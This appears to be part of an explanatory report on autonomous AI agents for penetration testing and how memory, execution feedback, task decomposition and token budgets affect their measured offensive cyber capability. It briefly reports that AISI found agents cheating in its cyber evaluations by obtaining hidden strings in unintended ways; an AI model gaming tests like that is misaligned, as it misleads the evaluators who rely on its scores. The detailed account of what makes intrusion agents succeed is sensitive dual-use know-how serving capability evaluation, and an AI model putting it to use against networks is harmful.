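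Peng and colleagues found that many frameworks passed information between agents poorly. In one, the agent that carried out tasks told the planning agent so little about its failures that the planner assigned nearly the same task again. VulnBot passes a plain-text summary from each phase of the test to the next, so anything the first phase misses is also missing from the later ones. Wang and colleagues saw VulnBot's agent mistake its own machine for the target and search there for the answer. In Intentest, by contrast, agents communicate only through a shared graph. A framework with a similar design came second in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, who credit its shared graphs with reducing the loss of information between agents.

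The framework that came first took almost the opposite approach. One agent explored the target and suggested several leads, and other agents pursued them separately with little further communication. The framework had no compaction, but it gave each agent a small task and a low limit on rounds, so the context overflowed in only one of the 22 tasks. Dividing a job well can evidently reduce the need for memory, at least when the parts are fairly independent. An intrusion in which every step depends on the one before would be harder to divide.

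### Comparisons of whole systems in 2026

Wang and colleagues report the largest advantage for structured memory. They compared Intentest with five other systems on web tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, and all six used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of the five was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the others were built for penetration testing. The published percentages correspond to 34 tasks.

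| System | Easy tasks solved (of 11) | Medium (of 11) | Hard (of 12) | Total (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88%) |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35%) |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (9%) |

Intentest solved twice as many tasks as the next best system, and its lead was greatest on the hard tasks. On the easy ones, its advantage over VulnBot, Claude Code and Pentest-R1 was not statistically significant. These results fit the idea that memory matters more in longer and more complicated tasks.

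But the comparison doesn't show that the graph of facts caused the difference, because the systems also had different tools, instructions and ways of dividing the work. Wang and colleagues could not remove the graph to test its effect, because the rest of Intentest depends on it. They describe their evidence for the graph's importance as "corroborating rather than conclusive".

Some of the baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Pentest-R1 is mainly a method of training a model for penetration testing, so a version that ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro probably lost most of the benefit. Claude Code's instructions allowed it to give up on a task that seemed unsolvable. On the hard tasks it stopped after 20.5 rounds on average, about half the limit of 40, so part of its deficit may come from giving up too early. Intentest solved tasks in seven rounds on average, so many tasks may have been too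 short for an agent to forget much.

Peng and colleagues tested their 13 specialised frameworks and two plain coding agents on 22 web tasks, with two runs each. The best framework scored 88 out of a possible 130 points. The plain agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, had only short instructions and a terminal, but they scored 72 and 69, higher than nine of the 13 frameworks. This weakens the case for elaborate scaffolds, but it doesn't show that agents do well without memory, because both products have built-in compaction. The plain agents also benefited from choosing their tools freely, while some frameworks made simple actions needlessly complicated.

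On the hard tasks, each plain agent earned 5 of the 40 available points. The framework with shared graphs scored highest, with 15, and Peng and colleagues credit its stored findings for its success on a task that combined several vulnerabilities. Both studies therefore suggest that structured records help most on difficult tasks, but neither measured their effect by removing them from an otherwise unchanged system.

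### Whether stronger models need less purpose-built memory

Plain coding agents have done well enough to suggest that a good model makes special memory unnecessary. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Out of 30 web tasks, the same simple agent solved 9 in at least one of three runs with GPT-4.1, and 19 with GPT-5. With both models, the agent kept its history in the context and wrote a summary when it became too long.

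The researchers then added an agent that reviewed each proposed action, and later another that planned the attack. With GPT-5, both versions also solved 19 tasks, but more reliably. The number of successful runs rose from 45 to 50 and then to 53 out of 90, while the average cost per task fell from $0.90 to $0.59. This comparison isolates the effect of the extra agents fairly well, because the model and memory handling stayed the same. It did not test how better memory would have affected either model's results.

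Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 also solved 19 of the 30 tasks, with one run per task. That is slightly more than the most successful GPT-5 version, which averaged fewer than 18 per run. But the model and the scaffold both differed, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

Lovelace and colleagues tested memory more directly by running two versions of PentestGPT with and without an extra memory layer, which kept notes on the parts of the target that the agent had already examined. The older version used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and a person carried out its commands. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran by itself, with a Supervisor that chose each task and an Executor that carried it out.

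The extra notes did not change how many machines either system broke into. The newer system succeeded in every run on all three practice machines, with or without them. It needed three decisions in both conditions on one machine, and on a second it averaged 9.3 without the notes and 9.0 with them. On the third, the average fell from 9.0 to 6.3 with the notes, but with only three runs in each condition the drop could easily be chance. The Supervisor consulted the notes, unlike the agent in Peng and colleagues' logs, which hardly ever read its own. In the three runs on the second machine, it looked at them before about half or more of its decisions.

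Memory also used up time and turns. The researchers tested the older system with and without notes on only one machine, which it broke into every time. The notes did not reduce the number of steps, and the model's reasoning time per step rose from 99 to 287 seconds because it had to write new entries each time. In an early version of the newer system, the Executor could also search the notes. In one task it spent so many turns searching that it ran out of turns one step before success.

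The newer system already stored its whole history in a database and showed the Supervisor a selection of it at each step. The experiment therefore compared this elaborate memory with an even larger one, and did not test whether Opus 4.8 needed help with memory. The agent also never forgot a result and repeated the task, so the notes had no such mistakes to correct. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that researchers should test memory only on targets that take long enough for the agent to forget things.

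The older system stalled on two of the machines after completing about half of the sub-tasks, while the newer one finished both. The comparison can't isolate the cause of this improvement, because the model, the scaffold, the memory and the person's role all changed together. It also can't show that the stronger model needed less purpose-built memory, because that model had more.

Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three runs in which the older system stalled. In all three, the agent kept trying variations of an approach that wasn't working, although the transcript contained information that could have led it further. One agent also forgot that it had already analysed some network traffic and analysed it again, but it later recovered and finally stalled because it misread a new finding.

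The researchers also ran the newer system three times on a longer target with Claude Opus 5 and without the extra notes. The system never gained a foothold. The Supervisor assigned 56 to 59 tasks in each run, nearly all to explore or test the target. It never assigned the same task twice, but it kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller pieces. Two of the runs ended with no recorded attempt to exploit what the agent had found. Better recall would probably not have helped much, because the agent had trouble committing to a plan.

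These results make planning a plausible bottleneck for strong models, but they come from six failed runs, and public solutions to the three practice machines may have been in the models' training data. Testing the claim about stronger models properly would take four conditions, with a weaker and a stronger model each running in the same scaffold with and without the memory. If S is the success rate, the claim predicts that

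S(strong, with memory) − S(strong, without) < S(weak, with memory) − S(weak, without).

None of these studies made that comparison. The tasks would also have to be hard enough that the stronger model fails some of them without memory, because memory can't improve a 100% success rate. The longer target might be suitable, and Lovelace and colleagues propose running it again with the extra notes switched on.

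## From writing code to running it

A record of findings is useful to an agent only if the agent can act on it. In the tests by Lovelace and colleagues, a person had to run the older system's commands, whereas the newer system ran its own. WormGPT's seller advertised code formatting, the least useful of the four things that "code output" can mean, and did not claim that the tool could run commands.

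### Four meanings of code output

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example asks for a short program that converts its old order amounts from pence to pounds. Code formatting makes the program easy to read and copy, but it doesn't affect whether the program correctly converts 1,200 pence to £12. The model can issue a tool call for the scaffold to run the program on the orders table. In the fullest sense of code output, the scaffold runs the program and returns the result to the model, which can then check the converted amounts and revise the program.

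A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. Anthropic notes that models now reach many software tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. This makes tools easier to connect, but a model can still make a correctly structured tool call that serves no purpose.

Models also often write exploit code that runs but doesn't work. *PentestEval* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the details of a known weakness in a test website and asked for a program or command that would exploit it. On average, 69% of the outputs ran without syntax errors, which are mistakes in the form of the code, but only 26% had the intended effect. In nearly half of the failures, the model had left out required parameters. The models still did better than looking up a ready-made attack in a public collection, which worked in only 6% of cases. But a test that only checks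 whether code compiles, like the one that academics ran on the criminal chatbots EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, probably overstates how useful the code is.

### Testing a guess and repairing it

An intruder has to guess many things about a network, such as which version of a program a server runs or whether an old password still works. Without feedback, a model has to guess correctly every time. When the scaffold runs the model's code and returns the output, a wrong guess often produces an error message that helps the model make a better one. Running code and returning the results therefore matters more than displaying code neatly, structuring it correctly or even getting the first draft right, because it lets a model make progress even when its first attempts are unreliable.

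In a second experiment, *PentestEval* took 36 outputs with syntax errors and returned the error messages to the models, which had up to five attempts to repair each output. On average, the models got 62% of the outputs to run. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a similar effect in software testing, where returning compiler errors to the model reduced failed compilations by 40% to 60% in some settings. Newer models may well do better. Both results concern only whether the code runs, and *PentestEval* did not check whether the repaired attacks worked.

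A person can run a chatbot's code and paste the error back into the chat, as testers did with GPT-4 in 2023. An agent can run its own code, read the error and revise the code dozens of times without human help.

Feedback only helps if something visibly goes wrong. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a feedback loop cannot react when code passes every visible test but fails a hidden requirement. The retailer's copying program had this problem, because £1,200 was a valid amount and no test failed. *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated survival game. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after many attempts, but they had more trouble preparing several stages ahead and remembering details when no error prompted them. If a search during an intrusion finishes normally but finds nothing, there may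 be nothing to find, or the agent may have searched from the wrong account.

### How errors add up over 32 steps

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, mentions a simulated corporate network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about twenty hours. If an agent gets one attempt at each step and succeeds with probability p, its chance of completing the whole chain is p³². If it can retry a failed step r times, the step fails only when all r + 1 attempts fail. The chance of completing the chain is then

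(1 − (1 − p)ʳ⁺¹)³².

| Success rate per attempt | Retries allowed per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1 | 27% |
| 80% | 2 | 77% |
| 95% | 0 | 19% |
| 99% | 0 | 72% |

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts and can retry each step once completes 96% of steps, because both attempts fail only 4% of the time. It is more likely to finish a task than an agent that succeeds in 95% of its attempts but can't retry.

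In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the version without retries to calculate how many steps a model can complete in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model can complete roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps at an overall success rate of s. With s at 50%, that is about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. An improvement that hardly shows on short tests can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

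The figures for retries assume that attempts are independent, that the agent notices every failure and that failing costs nothing. In a real intrusion, some failures go unnoticed, some retries repeat the original mistake and some failures alert a defender. Let f be the share of failed first attempts that lead to a fair second attempt. With one retry, a step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × f × p.

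When p is 80% and f is 100%, the agent completes the chain 27% of the time, as before. That drops to 16% when f is 90% and to 1.7% when f is 50%. Most of the benefit of retrying depends on the agent recognising its failures, learning from them and not getting caught.

Attempts are rarely independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the network will probably fail again for the same reason. Earlier errors can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem,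 so it may matter less for current agents. The task was also much simpler than breaking into a network.

A failed step, such as a rejected login or a crashed program, may alert defenders, who can lock the account or disconnect the machine. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which studied agents in simulated networks, also found that they left warning signals when defences were active.

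The formula can also be too pessimistic, since a real network may offer several routes to the same objective and an agent may retry more than once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests long runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. The large differences between repeated runs in *AgentCyberRange* fit this description, though a chain of independent steps with a middling chance of success would also produce them.

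### Incalmo and its translation layer

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested what happens when a model no longer has to write the commands for an attack. They first tried several existing systems, in which models wrote their own commands, on ten simulated networks. These systems almost always failed. In the best of them, 47% to 90% of the tasks the model attempted were irrelevant to its goal, depending on the model and the network. The model also carried out 6% to 41% of tasks incorrectly.

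Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model outputs a general instruction, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs turn it into specific actions. Incalmo also keeps a structured record of the network that the model can query, and it includes a service that suggests possible routes through the network.

The researchers then compared Incalmo with the best existing system on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each network. Incalmo reached at least one important target, such as a sensitive database, in 37 networks, while the other system did so in only 3. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. But it found every important target in only 9, partly because the model sometimes stopped after reaching the first one.

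Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the high-level tasks, the models had to choose from 19 smaller predefined actions, and none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks tested. When the models kept the high-level tasks but lost access to the record and the route suggestions, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full system. This suggests that the translation layer contributed more than the model's access to external memory. However, the programs that carried out the tasks still used the record, so the experiment did not test Incalmo without memory.

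The translation layer also supplied a good deal of skill, since its programs contained reliable methods for each task and could look up attacks on known vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five programs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 in three of the networks, the system failed on all three, although it could still succeed when they replaced certain programs one at a time. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that a layer like this hides an important weakness, because the model no longer has to recover from its own faulty commands. The networks also had no active defenders. Still, Incalmo shows that the models of 2025 could often plan well enough to cross an undefended network when reliable software carried out each task.

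Newer models depend on such software less. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a January post by Anthropic, which reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the test networks with only standard, open-source tools. In one comparison by Anthropic, the older Sonnet 3.5 without Incalmo spent its time exploring its own machine and gave up before looking for any targets. Sonnet 4.5 found a target by itself, recognised a publicly known vulnerability and, in the post's words, wrote code to exploit it "without needing to look it up or iterate on it".

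Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that a new version of Claude Mythos had completed all of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. The strongest models therefore probably no longer need a translation layer to cross such networks. Running one of them on Incalmo's networks with and without the layer would test this directly. Weaker models may still benefit a great deal. In a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 used Incalmo to copy the data from all the databases, while Sonnet 4 without it got a single file.

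### Where agents fail

Better execution leaves other weaknesses, particularly in longer tasks. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by the five penetration-testing agents in their 2026 study. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or had the right idea but wrote a faulty command. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly or lost track of what it had found. On web tasks of one to three steps, 68% of failures came from gaps in tools and knowledge, while on a network that required five to ten steps, 79% came from bad planning or losing track of findings. Adding tool documentation to PentestGPT raised its score on the web tasks from 27% to 38%, but such improvements would presumably help less in a long intrusion.

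*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar decline. Agents did relatively well on single known vulnerabilities, worse when they had to identify the right target among several machines, and worst on complete attacks and on getting past defences. Compounding errors could explain some of the decline, but the longer tasks were also more ambiguous and involved stronger opposition.

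*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, September 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, looked more closely at the causes. It used the system from *Autonomous Adversary*, in which one model plans and writes commands, a program runs them, and a second copy of the model decides whether each step succeeded. The agents had to move through a simulated company network in two scenarios, the second more complex than the first. In some runs, a human expert supplied the list of steps. In others, the model wrote its own list from a stated goal or had to explore the network before deciding what to do.

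Five other models, acting as judges, read the complete record of each run and chose the main weakness that held the agent back. The table gives the most common choice for 23 runs by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus has no result in one setting because a provider's safety filter blocked one of the judges.

| Who decided on the steps | Simpler scenario | More complex scenario |
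|---|---|---|
| A human expert | Execution in 3 runs, a tie in 1 | Planning in 2 runs, recovery in 1, a tie in 1 |
| The model, from a stated goal | Planning in 4 runs | Execution in 3 runs, a tie in 1 |
| The model, after exploring the network | Planning in 2 runs, recovery in 1, a tie in 1 | Planning in 3 runs |

Planning was the main weakness in 11 runs and tied for main weakness in four others. The judges often found that an agent had based its plan on something it had never checked, such as access to an account it did not yet have.

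Execution was the main weakness in six runs, in which the agent had a workable plan but got the commands wrong, for example by leaving a placeholder where a real value belonged. In the simpler scenario, this was the usual problem when an expert supplied the steps, perhaps because the expert had already done the planning. That explanation doesn't fit the more complex scenario, where execution problems dominated when the model wrote its own steps, and no agent got past the seventh of the expert's ten steps. Mamun and colleagues had earlier found that expert plans raised the share of completed tasks but that failures remained common. Human guidance may still help real attackers a good deal, and in the recent campaigns that Anthropic (2026) describes, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

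Misreading results was not the main weakness in any of the 23 runs, but this is partly due to how Lohrasbi and colleagues defined their categories. The second copy of the model did much of the interpreting, and the judges could count its errors as a fault of the surrounding system. In each setting, the judges concluded in at least 72% of their judgments that this system had contributed to the agent's difficulties. The second copy sometimes accepted the creation of a file, or the start of a program, as proof that a step had worked, so the agent had no reason to retry a step that had actually failed. A separate model rated the second copy's explanations for caution, and they scored 0.92 out of 1 when it declared a failure but 0.70 when it declared a success.

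Poor recovery from failure was the main weakness in only two runs, but it was very common. In 92 of 115 judgments, the judges saw no meaningful change of approach after a failure. They did not count a new tool or different wording as a change if the agent kept the same mistaken assumption. In several cases, an agent assumed that an account from one part of the network would work in another, and kept trying it by different methods. Such retries help much less than the 32-step calculation assumes, because they all fail for the same reason.

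These counts don't show how often agents fail in general. Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the best run for each combination of model and setting, so average runs were probably worse. No human checked the judges' conclusions, and in 11 of the 23 runs fewer than four of the five judges agreed on the main weakness. There was no active defender, so agents lost only time and tokens when they repeated a mistake. In one better run, Opus 4.5 failed to obtain an administrator's credentials one way, then switched to a different method and completed the objective.

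## How token budgets change measured capability

An agent's measured capability depends partly on its token budget, because an agent that repeats a mistake can still recover if it has enough tokens left to try something else. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the result because agents lost track of their work or got stuck long before they ran out of tokens.

An agent needs enough recent history in its context to choose the next step in a long run, and some sign from the target of whether the last step worked. It also needs compaction, or the run ends when the context window is full. An agent that added 2,000 tokens to its history each turn, and re-sent the whole history every time, would fill a 200,000-token window after 100 turns. It would have processed about 10 million tokens by then and could not use any more. If the scaffold instead summarised the history down to 10,000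 tokens whenever it reached 130,000, a budget of 50 million tokens would last about 700 turns, but by the end the agent would be relying on 11 successive summaries of its earlier work.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used this threshold of 130,000 tokens in tests for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The paper builds on experiments that AISI published in March 2026.

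### The March 2026 experiments

AISI ran these experiments with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or calls to the model. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

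Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks, which is about six tasks if the experiment covered the 71 capture-the-flag tasks that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from one million to two million.

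A single long attempt was cheap. AISI's runs averaged about $10 and never cost more than $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost $20 or less, though a few of the hardest came close to $100. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Newer models made better use of long runs than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters. But an older model might have done better with a scaffold designed around its weaknesses. The samples showed that success rose with the budget, but they were too small to measure the success rates precisely. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This could have inflated some of the success rates, if agents obtained the hidden string in a way the designers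 did not intend.

### What the 50 million tokens consist of

Fifty million tokens of new text would be about 37 million English words, but most of an agent's tokens aren't new because the scaffold keeps re-sending the history. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens toward the budget. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the institute's evaluation software, confirms that a token limit covers all tokens by default and that cached text, which the provider has already processed, counts as input. AISI's totals therefore almost certainly include repeated text each time the model receives it.

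In *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), input made up 99.1% of an agent's tokens across 60 general tasks, and 94.6% of that input was cached. If AISI's security runs were similar, a 50-million-token attempt would contain about 3 million tokens of new text, including 450,000 that the model wrote.

This also helps explain the low cost. In an example price list in AISI's manual, ordinary input to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens, while reading cached text costs $0.10. At those prices, a run with these proportions would cost about $16, compared with about $104 without the discount.

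When re-read text counts toward the budget, how long the budget lasts depends partly on the scaffold. If the agent in the first example compacted its history at 65,000 tokens instead of 130,000, the same budget would last for about 1,300 turns instead of 700. So there is no fixed rate for converting between AISI's 50 million tokens and Irregular's 1,000 turns. The trend within one scaffold is less affected. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives general-purpose agents 100 million tokens per task and also counts cached input. It notes that this way of counting moves the curves sideways on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change their shape.

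### Capability curves

AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* argues that evaluators should report a curve instead of a single score. The research non-profit METR (2026) similarly treats ability as a score that depends on how much money, time or tokens someone spends.

To draw such a curve, AISI records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. If κᵢ is that number for attempt i, and N is the number of attempts, the curve at budget t is

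S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

S(t) counts the attempts that succeed within t tokens, so failed attempts don't add to it. One set of long runs can produce the whole curve, because each run also shows what would have happened with a smaller budget. If S(t) is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues plotted success rate against token budget for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, each with five attempts at the 71 security tasks. By the paper's test, all ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. A curve passes if the rate of gain over the last doubling of the budget would add at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase. With 355 attempts per model, only two additional successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are needed to pass. The result rules out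 a completely flat curve, but some models may have had little left to gain.

Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Between the oldest and newest models, reach on security tasks of average difficulty rose by about 49 percentage points in the fitted trend. Reliability, the success rate on the tasks within reach, rose by about 22 points. The newer models also needed about a quarter as many output tokens to solve a task. Reach and reliability both improved faster than average on hard tasks, so a test with a small token budget would tend to miss the tasks where models improved most.

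Security seems to be one of the fields where extra tokens help most. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the usual maximum of 16 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This is plausible, but the SWE-Bench Pro result shows that being able to run code isn't enough. Agents on that benchmark already had a lot of computation, and many that failed had settled on one wrong answer.

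Newer models gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on AISI's security tasks, but this trend is much less clear in some other fields. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful token budget has grown over time.

In the security tests, the models were told whether they had found the right string and could continue if they hadn't. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback only in other fields. On difficult academic questions, allowing further answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it wasn't. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are closer to security work, the gains were 12 and 8 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. A real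 intruder would see whether a login worked, but might get no confirmation that a copied file was the valuable one.

Sources often report scores without the token budget, so readers can't place them on a curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked how 61 sources had run their tests and found that 42 gave no token budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI also expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that a model completes at a stated success rate. It timed experts on over a third of its security tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From the model's results, it then estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. The later post uses a logistic fit, which normally has the form

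P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log T)),

where T is the human time for the task and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. The 80% horizon is the value of T at which a − b·log T equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports time horizons measured with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, including 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. METR's results for software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

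AISI knew that a limit of 2.5 million tokens understated what these models could do. It kept the limit because it wanted to compare new models with old ones, and because the models succeeded so often without the limit that AISI could not calculate their time horizons.

The later post estimates that, at the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's earlier figure of 4.7 months covers a different period, so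 dividing it by 1.6 would not give the new doubling time.

These results are fairly consistent. At one doubling every 79 days, the middle of the range for the smaller budget, the horizon doubles 4.6 times in a year. A trend 60% steeper adds 2.8 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by seven, the same as the ratio of 14 hours to 2. This implies that a year earlier the extra tokens would have made almost no difference at the frontier, which agrees with AISI's account of older models levelling off early.

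The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. In the earlier post, the longest task took 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. When a model hardly ever fails, the results can't show how long a task must be before it starts failing. AISI could still produce an estimate because it used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of a and b, but that estimate depends partly on the penalty. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task tested.

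In independent tests by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus used a lower success threshold than AISI, which makes these horizons longer than AISI's would be for the same model, but the budget had a similarly large effect.

### How tokens relate to human working time

AISI explains the longer horizons partly by the length of the work. For 78 security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared the human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. In a footnote, AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If T is the human time and A is a constant, that would normally mean

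tokens = A × T^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0.

According to the footnote, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. These round figures don't fit the exponent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an hour-long task should need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. An increase from thousands to millions, a factor of about 1,000, would require an exponent of 1.7. Even the smallest increase that fits those figures, from just under 10,000 tokens to one million, would require an exponent above 1.1. A thousandfold increase from an hour to a 40-hour week would require an exponent of about 1.9.

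AISI's best-known example fits the exponent better. A simulated intrusion that would take an expert about 20 hours needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate, with an exponent of 1, a week's work would need about 60 million tokens rather than billions. But AISI also cites a software project worth weeks of human work on which a model used up to a billion tokens. The two figures in the footnote may describe different things, such as the run that used the fewest tokens and a typical one. AISI may also have fitted human time as a power of tokens, which would bring the numbers closer together. With an exponent of 0.7 in that direction, an hour-long task would need about 350 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. McFadyen and colleagues don't settle the matter, since they define a task's difficulty by how often models solve it, and AISI lists the work on the power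 law as forthcoming. Until it appears, the round figures are a poor basis for predicting how many tokens a long intrusion would need.

The exponent also can't predict horizons directly. If tokens were the only limit and α were 1, a budget 20 times as large would make the horizon 20 times as long, but AISI found increases of six to seven times. Longer tasks evidently fail for other reasons too, and succeeding 80% of the time probably takes many more tokens than the successful run that used the fewest.

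The time a human would need is only a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use on a given task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the tokens that agents used on 500 software faults with experts' estimates of how long each repair would take. The rank correlation was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This result doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because most of the repairs were fairly short and the study measured typical rather than minimum token use. But it means that a small budget will sometimes cut off a task that a human would find easy.

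### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent's operator can use a token budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several short ones. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The operator could instead use those 50 million tokens for 25 attempts of 2 million each.

How well these would do depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks. If each short attempt at task i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. The table shows four sets of tasks that all have a 5% success rate in a single short attempt.

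| Chance of success in one short attempt | Tasks solved in 25 short attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 72% |
| One in six on 30% of tasks, none on the rest | 30% |
| One in two on 10% of tasks, none on the rest | 10% |
| Certain on 5% of tasks, none on the rest | 5% |

If the model has a 5% chance of solving each task, the short attempts would do far better than the long one. If it always solves the same 5% of tasks, repeating the attempt adds nothing and only a longer run can help. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to repeat each task to tell them apart.

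Real tasks probably differ a good deal in how likely a model is to solve them. In Nordio and Lotto's tests, the larger model had an average 23% chance of solving a task in one attempt, and it solved 41% of tasks when given five. If its chance had been 23% on every task, five independent attempts would have solved 73% of them.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, though not on security tasks. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. The short runs overtook the long one only once the total budget was large, between 5 million and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with split runs on TerminalBench. If security tasks behave like these, long uninterrupted runs will matter more as models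 improve.

In a much smaller experiment, feedback was of little use until the model had enough tokens per attempt to act on it. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing separate attempts with a loop that revised its code after feedback. With 1,000 tokens per attempt, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000, separate attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%.

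These comparisons count a set of parallel runs as a success if any one of them succeeds. That is reasonable for a capture-the-flag task, where finding the hidden string proves that the agent has finished. But in a defended network, any of the 25 attempts could alert the defenders and spoil the rest.

### Cost per success

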